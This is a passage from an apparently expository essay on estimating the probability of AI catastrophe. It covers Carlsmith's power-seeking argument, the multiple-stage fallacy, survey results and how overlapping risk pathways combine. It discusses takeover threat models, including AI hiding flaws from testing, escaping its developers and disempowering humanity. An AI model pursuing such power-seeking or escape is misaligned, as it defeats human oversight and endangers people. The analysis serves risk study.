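Whether these differences matter depends on how good the futures without doom would be. Growiec and Prettner assume that the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year if AI doesn't take over. If a well-behaved AI does take over, growth could reach 20 to 30 percent a year. They then calculate how much risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for all humanity would accept for the faster growth.

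Suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and that the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 45 percent. If extinction is worth 0 and a future without takeover is worth 1, a thriving future under AI must be worth about 1.83.

With these values, two people with exactly the same p(doom) can disagree about whether transformative AI should be built. Raising p₄ in the last column from 10 to 16 percent brings its total to 19.5 percent, equal to the middle column. If every doom is worth 0, the expected value is 0.89 for the middle column and 1.31 for the adjusted last column. A planner with the middle column's beliefs would therefore prefer that nobody built transformative AI, while a planner with the adjusted last column's beliefs would want it built.

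Growiec and Prettner think extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer, and that welfare has a ceiling. In one of their settings with such a ceiling, the planner accepts a risk of only 0.28 percent. (They write 0.0028 percent in the text, but their table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.) The two columns then both have an expected value of 0.81, because every future without doom is worth about the same.

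The timing of doom still matters. At the planner's 3 percent discount rate, extinction 50 years after a takeover destroys about 22 percent of the value that immediate extinction would. A total risk of 19.5 percent is therefore more than four times as bad if the extinction would be immediate than if it would come 50 years after a takeover. People who don't discount the lives of later generations would see a much smaller difference.

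The four probabilities are guesses, and Growiec and Prettner warn against attributing them to the well-known people whose overall estimates they resemble. The comparison still shows that a p(doom) isn't enough to decide whether to build a technology, because it leaves out the benefits and when the harm would happen.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the figures in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on estimates of the risk, but not to researchers or companies making them. In their view, a state that bans the open release of AI models, for example, owes an explanation to the people who lose by it, and shouldn't restrict anyone's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a trusted theory, or showing a good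 record of forecasts. They argue that all three are missing for extinction from AI.

Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths so far for a good trend line, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

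Hickman replies that other serious risks have the same problem. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compares forecasting nuclear war to predicting a modern American election using only the results from before 1804. Governments need a nuclear policy anyway. She also notes that Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, while some commentators were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was useful, but it concerned an event a few weeks away that resembled earlier invasions, so it is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction by 2100 are reliable.

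Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is no theory to base an estimate on is harder to dispute. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts, and they understand the physics well enough to work out what size would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI companies and governments will behave. Growiec and Prettner's equation doesn't provide one, because it only combines probabilities that somebody has to guess.

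Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about track records with a thought experiment. Two forecasters answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overestimates very small risks. With the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that the first forecaster is better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect systematic overestimates of rare risks.

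That conclusion is too strong. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. Asking only about rare events would help far more. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1 percent were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 percent. The bigger difficulty is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to forecasting extinction from AI, so the argument about track records depends on the one about reference classes.

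Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the view that beliefs come in degrees that should follow the rules of probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly accept that a unique event can have a probability. They object that estimates of the probability of doom from AI are unreliable. The 2022 tournament is good evidence for that, since the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

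They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside the reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. This assumes that leaving AI unrestricted is the neutral choice. Someone who expects AI to kill them could say that its developers owe them a justification too.

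Hickman's broader reply is that refusing to give a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Suppose a treaty would cost 1 percent of everything at stake and cut the risk from AI by a fifth. It is worth the cost if

p × 1/5 > 1/100, or p > 5 percent

A government that accepts these numbers but rejects the treaty because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 5 percent. It doesn't need a more exact estimate, since it would reject the treaty whether the risk were 4 percent or one in a billion. It might also reject the treaty for another reason, such as a lack of public consent.

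Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Governments can adopt these policies without agreeing on a number. An expensive treaty is not such a policy, so officials still have to judge whether the risk is large enough to justify it, though they need not base that judgement on a published p(doom).

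The two sides agree on more than the essay's title suggests. In a preface to the 2026 reissue, Narayanan and Kapoor write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Like Hickman, they want people to forecast nearer developments in AI, where forecasters can build a track record. These questions also need carefully defined terms. Metaculus users gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

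### How precise a figure should be

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* appeared about a year after an article in which the same author gave a figure of 3.38 percent. An estimate may change that much for good reasons, but it's hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish 17.42 percent from 17.43 percent.

Rounding can still lose information. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that rounding geopolitical forecasts into coarser categories made them less accurate. The researchers could check those forecasts against actual outcomes, so the finding can't show how many digits of a p(doom) are meaningful.

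The Brier score would be a poor guide to how much rounding matters for small probabilities. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster rounds it to *r*, the average penalty rises by (*p* − *r*)². Rounding 17.42 percent to 17 adds about 0.000018. Rounding 0.38 percent to zero adds less, about 0.000014, although it turns a risk of 1 in 263 into no risk. For small probabilities, it makes more sense to think in ratios and ask whether a forecaster can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

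### What "10 to 90 percent" can mean

Many people give a range instead of a single number, and *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends this to anyone without a well-calibrated point estimate. But a range such as "10 to 90 percent" can describe at least three states of mind.

The speaker may be dividing their confidence among several models of the world. Suppose one model implies a 10 percent risk and another implies 90 percent. If the speaker thinks the two are equally likely to be right, their overall probability is 50 percent. If they give the first model 80 percent of the weight, their overall probability is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26 percent.

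A weighted average like this can look odd when the models differ greatly. Someone who gives 90 percent of the weight to a model with a 0.1 percent risk, and the rest to one with a 50 percent risk, has an overall credence of about 5 percent, roughly fifty times the risk under the model they think most likely. For this reason Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calls averages misleading and prefers to show the whole distribution. The average is still the right figure for a single bet, but the distribution shows how much the speaker could learn by finding out which model is right.

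A range can also be a prediction about the speaker's own future opinion. A person at 50 percent today might expect a year of study to move them anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. Their present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who is sure the year will leave them at 70 percent or higher should already be at 70 or higher.

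Finally, the speaker may be refusing to commit to any number within the range. Geoffrey Irving's old answer of "10 to 90 percent" was probably closest to this. A listener shouldn't turn such an answer into 50 percent, because the speaker hasn't said that the middle is any more likely than the ends.

Someone who gives only a wide range instead of a single number can still have enough to make a decision. The treaty in the earlier example is worth its cost at any risk above 5 percent, so someone who says "10 to 90 percent" should support it. If the treaty cost six times as much, the threshold would be 30 percent, and they would have to narrow the range before deciding.

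## Splitting one pathway into conditional steps

A forecaster with a wide range can try to narrow it by choosing one pathway to catastrophe, splitting it into steps and estimating each step separately. The total then comes from the chain rule, which extends the multiplication rule to any number of events. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose companies build AI capable of a takeover in 600 of 1,000 equally likely futures. In 300 of those 600, the AI has goals that conflict with people's, and in 60 of those 300, it takes over. The three probabilities are 60, 50 and 20 percent, and their product is 6 percent, or 60 futures out of 1,000.

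The 20 percent is a share of the 300 futures in which the first two steps have happened. The steps don't have to be independent, but each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied the chain rule to one pathway, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity. Bates later searched two forums for arguments about AI catastrophe that gave explicit steps and probabilities, and found only this argument and ten reviews of it.

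Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. The argument covers the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
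|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
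| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for most of these numbers. He left a 20 percent chance that premise 2 is false because collections of specialized systems might do the work without any of them planning or understanding power. He gave premise 3 only 40 percent, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the systems were hiding them. For premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on that scale falls far short of ending human control.

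He rounded the product to 5 percent and asked readers to treat it as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

These figures are Carlsmith's estimates from April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall probability to over 10 percent. Bates could find no revised probabilities for the individual premises, so it isn't clear which ones Carlsmith had come to think more likely.

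### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for getting a misleadingly low probability by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. The term covers three separate criticisms, all of which Carlsmith discusses in his report.

**People don't fully suppose that the earlier steps are true.** Someone might give equal weight to two views of how well society handles dangerous technology. On the grim view, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of happening once the previous ones have. On the hopeful view, each has a 30 percent chance. Averaging the two views gives the first step a 60 percent chance. The person might then give the other two steps 60 percent as well, which puts the chance of all three at about 22 percent.

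But if the first step happens, that is evidence for the grim view. Its weight should rise from 50 percent to 0.45 / 0.60 = 75 percent, which makes the second step 75 percent likely. If the second step happens too, the grim view's weight rises to 90 percent and the third step becomes 84 percent likely. The correct total is

0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.378

or about 38 percent. This equals the average of the totals on the two views, 72.9 and 2.7 percent. The person's answer of 22 percent was too low because they judged the later steps as if they had learned nothing from the earlier ones.

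This mistake can also make a total too high. A trillion dollars of damage from AI might frighten governments into acting, so premise 4 could make premise 5 less likely. Someone who ignored the governments' reaction would overestimate the chance of disempowerment.

**People avoid probabilities near 100 percent.** If someone never gives a step more than 90 percent, adding steps lowers the total even when the steps are not in doubt. Three steps at 90 percent multiply to 73 percent, and ten multiply to 35 percent. If each of the ten steps really had a 99 percent chance, the total should be 90 percent.

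The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. The step "a company releases the system" could be split into three: the company finishes training it, managers approve the release, and no regulator blocks it. If the original step had a 90 percent chance, the three new ones should average about 96.5 percent, so that their product stays at 90 percent. Someone who gives each new step 90 percent lowers the estimate to 73 percent just by describing the release in more detail.

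A reluctance to use probabilities near zero would instead make the product too high. If a step has a 0.1 percent chance and a cautious forecaster gives it 1 percent, that error alone makes the product ten times too high. Critics of long chains usually have in mind a reluctance to use probabilities near one, but a forecaster could have both.

**Catastrophe can happen even if some of the premises are false.** Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true, which is only a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without the strong incentives in premise 2. Systems that don't quite qualify as APS might also seek power. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking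 AI, such as those caused by people misusing AI.

The last three premises more or less describe the catastrophe, so most of the missing risk would have to come from futures in which premise 2 or 3 is false. In a reply to a critic, Carlsmith doubted that such futures accounted for more than about half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, counting them could at most roughly double his total.

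### Replies, and a shorter version of the argument

The chain rule is a theorem, so the criticisms can only apply to the numbers people put into it or the event they use the product to estimate. Carlsmith also replies that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some outcomes need many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook that. Someone asked for the chance of an AI takeover may imagine one vivid story and forget that it depends on a company releasing the system and on nobody managing to stop it. Some forecasters split geopolitical questions into steps because they think people are too quick to expect a crisis to become a war.

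Carlsmith wrote a version with three premises to test whether the number of premises was affecting his answer. He gave 65 percent to APS systems being feasible, 35 percent to alignment being much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems, and 20 percent to those systems then disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6 percent, close to the original 5.1 percent.

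The probabilities of his last three premises multiply to 24.7 percent, but he gave the single step that replaced them only 20 percent. If splitting up the steps had lowered his estimate, merging them should have raised it. The comparison isn't exact, because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems.

He also turned the premises around, so that each one described a way for things to go well. In the short version, APS systems have a 35 percent chance of not being feasible. If they are feasible, there is a 65 percent chance that alignment isn't much harder. If it is much harder, there is still an 80 percent chance that the systems don't disempower humanity. Any one of these is enough to avoid the catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding it is

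0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.9545

This is exactly 100 percent minus the 4.55 percent from the other wording, because Carlsmith deliberately kept his probabilities consistent. The exercise could have revealed that he found 80 percent safety less believable than 20 percent disaster, but he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises and doubted that the check did much to remove bias. A stronger test would be to give each version to different people who had never seen the others.

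### How reviewers answered the premises

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the argument, and Carlsmith collected their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky).

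Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. When the probabilities are converted to log-odds, the answers are positively correlated for 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises. This is much weaker evidence than 13 heads in 15 coin tosses, because there were only about a dozen reviewers and the pairs share premises.

The correlation also doesn't prove that any reviewer made a mistake. Someone who expects AI to improve in sudden leaps has good reason to think both that alignment will be hard and that people will fail to correct a system that goes wrong. But the correlation matters to a reader who can't decide which reviewers to trust. Like the person torn between the grim and hopeful views, that reader should give more weight to the pessimists' answers about the later premises if the early ones come true.

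The clearest sign of the fallacy among the reviewers comes from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who worried about it in his review. His six answers multiply to about 44 percent, but his overall figure was 65 percent. Most of the other reviewers' overall figures are the products of their answers.

### The superforecasters' answers

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, ten of them AI experts, to assess Carlsmith's premises. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform with other superforecasters. The group last updated its forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The last two columns of the table give medians, except in the row for the product.

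| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Working alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
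| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In 2022 the product of the conditional probabilities was about three times the overall estimate, but in 2023 the overall estimate was about five times the product. The 2023 gap looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, since the forecasters apparently thought catastrophe more likely when they considered it as a whole. The 2022 gap is the reverse of what the fallacy would produce.

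Neither gap is good evidence about the fallacy, because the product of the medians isn't generally the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters judge a chain of two steps. The first gives the steps probabilities of 10 and 100 percent, the second gives 100 and 10, and the third gives 10 and 10. Their products are 10, 10 and 1 percent, so the median product is 10 percent. But the median answer at each step is also 10 percent, and those medians multiply to 1 percent, which leaves a tenfold gap even though all three forecasters multiplied correctly.

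Comparing each forecaster's overall probability with the product of their own six answers avoids this problem. In the 2022 round, 18 people gave a probability for every premise and an overall probability. For 12 of them, the overall probability roughly equals the product, which suggests that they calculated it instead of judging the conclusion separately. Five gave a higher overall probability and one gave a lower one.

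Two of those five account for the largest gaps. One forecaster's answers multiply to 0.007 percent, against an overall estimate of 5 percent, and the other's multiply to 0.4 percent, against 15 percent. Both forecasters' overall estimates equal their answers to premise 5, so they may have misunderstood one of the questions. The survey asked whether forecasters would have given a different probability if they had estimated the conclusion directly, but the result is hard to ignore after just multiplying six numbers. Asking one group only for the conclusion and another only for the steps would give better evidence.

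The exercise showed where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed. By 2023 they were more pessimistic than he had been about the first three premises, and far less pessimistic about the last three. Their estimates differed by the largest ratio on whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the disempowerment of humanity, which they put at 5 percent and he had put at 40. Someone who compared only the totals, their 1 percent and his 5, might have guessed that the superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly or to be easier to align.

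Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions. He was especially unwilling to defer on premise 6, because whether losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question of ethics.

### Multiplying the steps to safety

Soares objected that Carlsmith's argument makes survival look too easy, because in a chain of steps to catastrophe, humanity is safe if any one step fails. Soares thinks survival needs many things to go right, so he would multiply the probabilities of the steps to safety instead.

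Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, had a similar objection. He compared the problem to a board game in which players look for positions that would almost guarantee a win. Here a winning position would be a world in which nobody is going to deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity. People who look only for routes to catastrophe, he argued, tend to think about one system and forget how many others there could be. If 20 companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

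1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Carlsmith replied that asking how humanity reaches a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse well-behaved AI. Lifland answered that one could still ask which situations would be stable enough to avoid a catastrophe, without asking whether they were good in other ways.

The two approaches can give very different answers to someone whose beliefs haven't changed at all. Suppose companies are certain to build AI capable of a takeover, and that a forecaster gives each of these safeguards a 50 percent chance of working, independently of the others:

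- Researchers find a reliable way to align such systems.
- Every company is willing to use any method that exists, even if it is expensive.
- Governments can shut down a system that goes wrong.

If the forecaster assumes catastrophe happens only when all three fail, its probability is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If the forecaster instead assumes safety requires all three to work, the probability of safety is 12.5 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 87.5 percent.

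The two answers differ because some safeguards may work while others fail. These mixed cases have a total probability of 75 percent. The chain to catastrophe counts all of them as safe, and the chain to safety counts all of them as catastrophes. To improve on both answers, the forecaster has to decide what would happen in each mixed case. Suppose a shutdown alone is enough to prevent a takeover, but alignment prevents one only if researchers find a method *and* every company is willing to use it.

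| What happens | Probability | Chain to catastrophe | Chain to safety | Judging each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards work | 12.5% | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Shutdown works, but at least one other safeguard fails | 37.5% | Safe | Catastrophe | Safe |
| Only shutdown fails | 12.5% | Safe | Catastrophe | Safe |
| Shutdown and one other safeguard fail | 25% | Safe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
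| All three safeguards fail | 12.5% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| **Total risk** | | **12.5%** | **87.5%** | **37.5%** |

Carlsmith's positively worded version didn't produce a gap like this because he only reworded his premises. In that version, humanity was still safe if any one step to catastrophe failed. Soares and Lifland disagree with him about which combinations of failures people would survive.

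Part of that disagreement is about whether later safeguards can make up for earlier failures. Carlsmith expected governments and companies to respond to smaller disasters by changing their practices, although he described several ways this could fail. Soares expected them to respond badly. He also thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to cause a major disaster but still weak enough for people to stop. If he is right, a failure of alignment is usually fatal, and most of the mixed cases should be counted as catastrophes.

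A chain of conditional steps can also produce a high probability of catastrophe. Soares gave 85 percent to APS systems being feasible, 95 percent to a version of the alignment premise, and 95 percent to catastrophe if both held, which multiplies to about 77 percent. The result is high because he used few steps and gave each a probability near 100 percent.

### When the step probabilities are uncertain

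Carlsmith gave each step a single probability and multiplied them together. In "Dissolving AI Risk", Bates asks what happens if each of those probabilities is itself uncertain. The essay's method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's argument but assumed that somebody invents AGI and dropped the 2070 deadline. They also excluded cases in which people deliberately give an AGI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7 percent, while the average direct estimate of the risk was 23.2 percent. Among the self-rated experts, the two figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent.

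The multiple-stage fallacy would produce gaps in this direction, but correlated answers could also explain part of them. If one person gives each of two steps 90 percent and another gives each 30 percent, their totals are 81 and 9 percent, which average 45 percent. Multiplying their average answers, 60 percent for each step, gives only 36 percent.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one multiplied together a randomly chosen answer for each step, usually from different respondents. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3 percent, while about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher. The simple mean was perhaps 15 percent, but the geometric mean (the 5,000th root of the product of all the results) was 1.6 percent.

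The results are skewed because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Suppose a chain has two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their median is 9 percent, but their mean is 25 percent because of the 81.

That mean of 25 percent is also what you get by ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying 50 percent by 50 percent. As long as the steps are independent, uncertainty about their probabilities lowers the median of the product but leaves its mean unchanged. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent in Bates's essay therefore comes mostly from reporting a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one. It doesn't show that people have overestimated the average risk, although Bates argues that the AI risk community systematically overestimates the danger.

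A geometric mean also depends heavily on the lowest results. A single result of zero would make it zero, whatever the other 4,999 were. Bates changed survey answers of 0 percent to 1 percent so the calculations would work, but did not change answers between 0 and 1 percent.

Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated. For example, researchers might reach AGI by copying a human brain, which could also make it easier to give the AGI human values. Random picks miss such connections and can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containing a misaligned system, even if no respondent holds both views.

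If the steps in the two-step example are either both 10 percent or both 90 percent, the possible products are 1 and 81 percent, and the mean rises from 25 to 41 percent. The geometric mean stays at 9 percent, so someone who looked only at that figure would miss the higher risk.

A government deciding whether to reduce the risk needs the mean. Take the treaty from earlier, which costs 1 percent of everything at stake, cuts the risk by a fifth, and is therefore worthwhile if the risk is above 5 percent. Suppose that officials are 90 percent confident in a model of the world with a 1 percent risk, and give the remaining 10 percent to a model with a 60 percent risk. The median risk is 1 percent, which suggests rejecting the treaty. But the mean is

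0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.069

Officials with these beliefs should expect catastrophe in about 69 of 1,000 such situations, and the treaty would prevent about 14 of those catastrophes. That benefit is worth 1.4 percent of what is at stake, more than the treaty's cost of 1 percent. The median does not reflect this benefit because it would be the same whether the risk in the worse model were 2 percent or 60 percent.

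Judging by the median, the risk is probably low, so the officials have reason to find out which model is right before they pay for the treaty. If they sign without knowing, their expected gain after costs is 0.38 percent of what is at stake. If they could find out first, they would sign only in the high-risk case, and the expected gain would be 0.10 × (0.12 − 0.01), or 1.1 percent. Bates likewise recommends that funders spend much more on learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

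## Adding up pathways that overlap

Carlsmith's argument covers only one pathway, power-seeking AI. A forecaster estimating the total risk also has to include others, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. Adding up the estimated risk from each pathway gives too high a total if two pathways can lead to the same catastrophe.

Suppose a misaligned AI system escapes its developers' control and bribes a laboratory worker to release a virus that kills everyone. Loss of control and misuse both play a part, so a forecaster who estimates the two risks separately may count this future twice.

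### Counting each future once

For two pathways, the rule for either-or events corrects the mistake by subtracting the overlap once. With three pathways the rule, called inclusion–exclusion, has more terms:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. Loss of control plays a part in a catastrophe in 80 of them, misuse in 50 and an AI-driven war in 40. Loss of control and misuse coincide in 20 futures, loss of control and war in 15, and misuse and war in 10. Those three overlaps all include the same 5 futures in which all three pathways play a part. The number of futures with a catastrophe is

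80 + 50 + 40 − 20 − 15 − 10 + 5 = 130

The total risk is therefore 13 percent, not 17. The 5 futures with all three pathways appear three times in the sum, and subtracting the pairs removes them three times, so the last term adds them back once.

Few forecasters state their overlaps. Without them, the separate risks only set limits on the total:

largest single risk ≤ total risk ≤ sum of the risks, or 100 percent if the sum is higher

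In the example, the total must lie between 8 and 17 percent. It would be 17 percent if no two pathways ever coincided, and 8 percent if misuse and war caused catastrophes only in futures where loss of control did too. If the three were independent, it would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 16.1 percent. Simple addition is therefore a decent shortcut when the risks are small and independent, but it badly overstates the total when they are large or tend to occur together.

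### Christiano's three figures

In 2023 Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the probability that most people die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20 percent. He gave 46 percent to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years. The three figures add up to 88 percent, nearly double his actual total of 46 percent, because the outcomes overlap.

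Christiano also gave enough detail to work out how much takeover and mass death overlap. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists his 20 percent for mass death as 11 percent from takeover and 9 percent from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 11 percent is the overlap, so the chance of takeover, mass death or both is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31 percent. He added 15 percent for other irreversible mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia, to reach 46 percent.

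| What happens | Probability | Figures that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die within ten years | 11% | All three |
| AI takeover, but most people don't die within ten years | 11% | Takeover, irreversible damage |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | Mass death, irreversible damage |
| Irreversible damage of some other kind | 15% | Irreversible damage |
| **Total** | **46%** | |

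The 22 and 20 percent figures by themselves show only that the chance of takeover or mass death was between 22 and 42 percent.

The table looks more exact than Christiano's beliefs were. He asked readers to treat the figures as accurate to about half a significant figure. He also said he had been imprecise about deaths without a takeover. By "most people" he meant more than half, and adding the full 9 percent to the total assumes humanity never recovers from losing that many people. If survivors sometimes rebuilt, the total would be a little below 46 percent.

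His three figures describe outcomes, not causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the two separately. Its outcomes are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, which may overlap, and its causes are misalignment, harmful use, organizational failure and competitive deployment. If a list mixes causes with outcomes, such as "misaligned AI" with "AI takeover", adding up its probabilities will almost certainly count some futures twice.

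### Eighteen risks of 10 percent

Even when we know the probability of each risk, the limits on the total can be so wide that we learn almost nothing about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. In late 2025 the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no further measures against it. For 18 of the 24, the average estimate was at least 10 percent.

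Suppose all 18 were exactly 10 percent. They would add up to 180 percent, which is impossible as a probability but does mean something. It is the expected number of categories that cause a catastrophe, 1.8 per future. All 18 might cause one together in 10 futures out of 100, with no catastrophe in the other 90, and the total risk would be 10 percent. Or two categories might cause one in 80 futures and a single category in the other 20, which makes the total 100 percent. If the 18 were independent, it would be

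1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they didn't assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophes in different categories are probably correlated. The experts' highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5 and 100 percent. These limits assume that the averages are consistent with one another, as one person's beliefs would be, but experts rated only the categories they knew about, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

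Some of the overlap comes from the definitions. One category covers people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and another covers dangerous capabilities, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, as the study acknowledges. The researchers who devised the 24 categories assigned each of 1,725 risk descriptions to a single category, but a real catastrophe could still match several descriptions.

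None of these totals is a p(doom), because "catastrophic" here means far less than existential. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Covid-19 passed both thresholds many times over. The scale also includes harms such as a global democratic collapse, which could be permanent, but the published averages don't separate these out. Forecasting tournaments cited by Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and their forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

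### A race as a common cause

The experts gave competition between AI developers or states, one of the 24 categories, a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The definition describes a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Much of the damage would then come from those systems and would also fall under other categories, such as misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

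A race also makes the other pathways dependent on one another. Suppose there is an even chance of an intense race, and each of 18 pathways has an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a race and a 2 percent chance without one. Each pathway's overall risk is still 10 percent. If the pathways are independent once we know whether there is a race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 97 percent with a race and 30 percent without one, which averages 64 percent. That is 21 points lower than the 85 percent for independent pathways, because the catastrophes now tend to occur in the same futures.

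The common cause can be an unknown fact as well as an event. A forecaster who is unsure how hard AI is to control should treat several pathways as dependent for that reason alone, since they would all be more likely if control turned out to be hard.

Pathways can also make each other less likely. A war that destroyed most chip factories might prevent anyone from building a system capable of a takeover. This kind of dependence reduces the overlap and brings the total probability closer to the sum of the pathways' individual probabilities.

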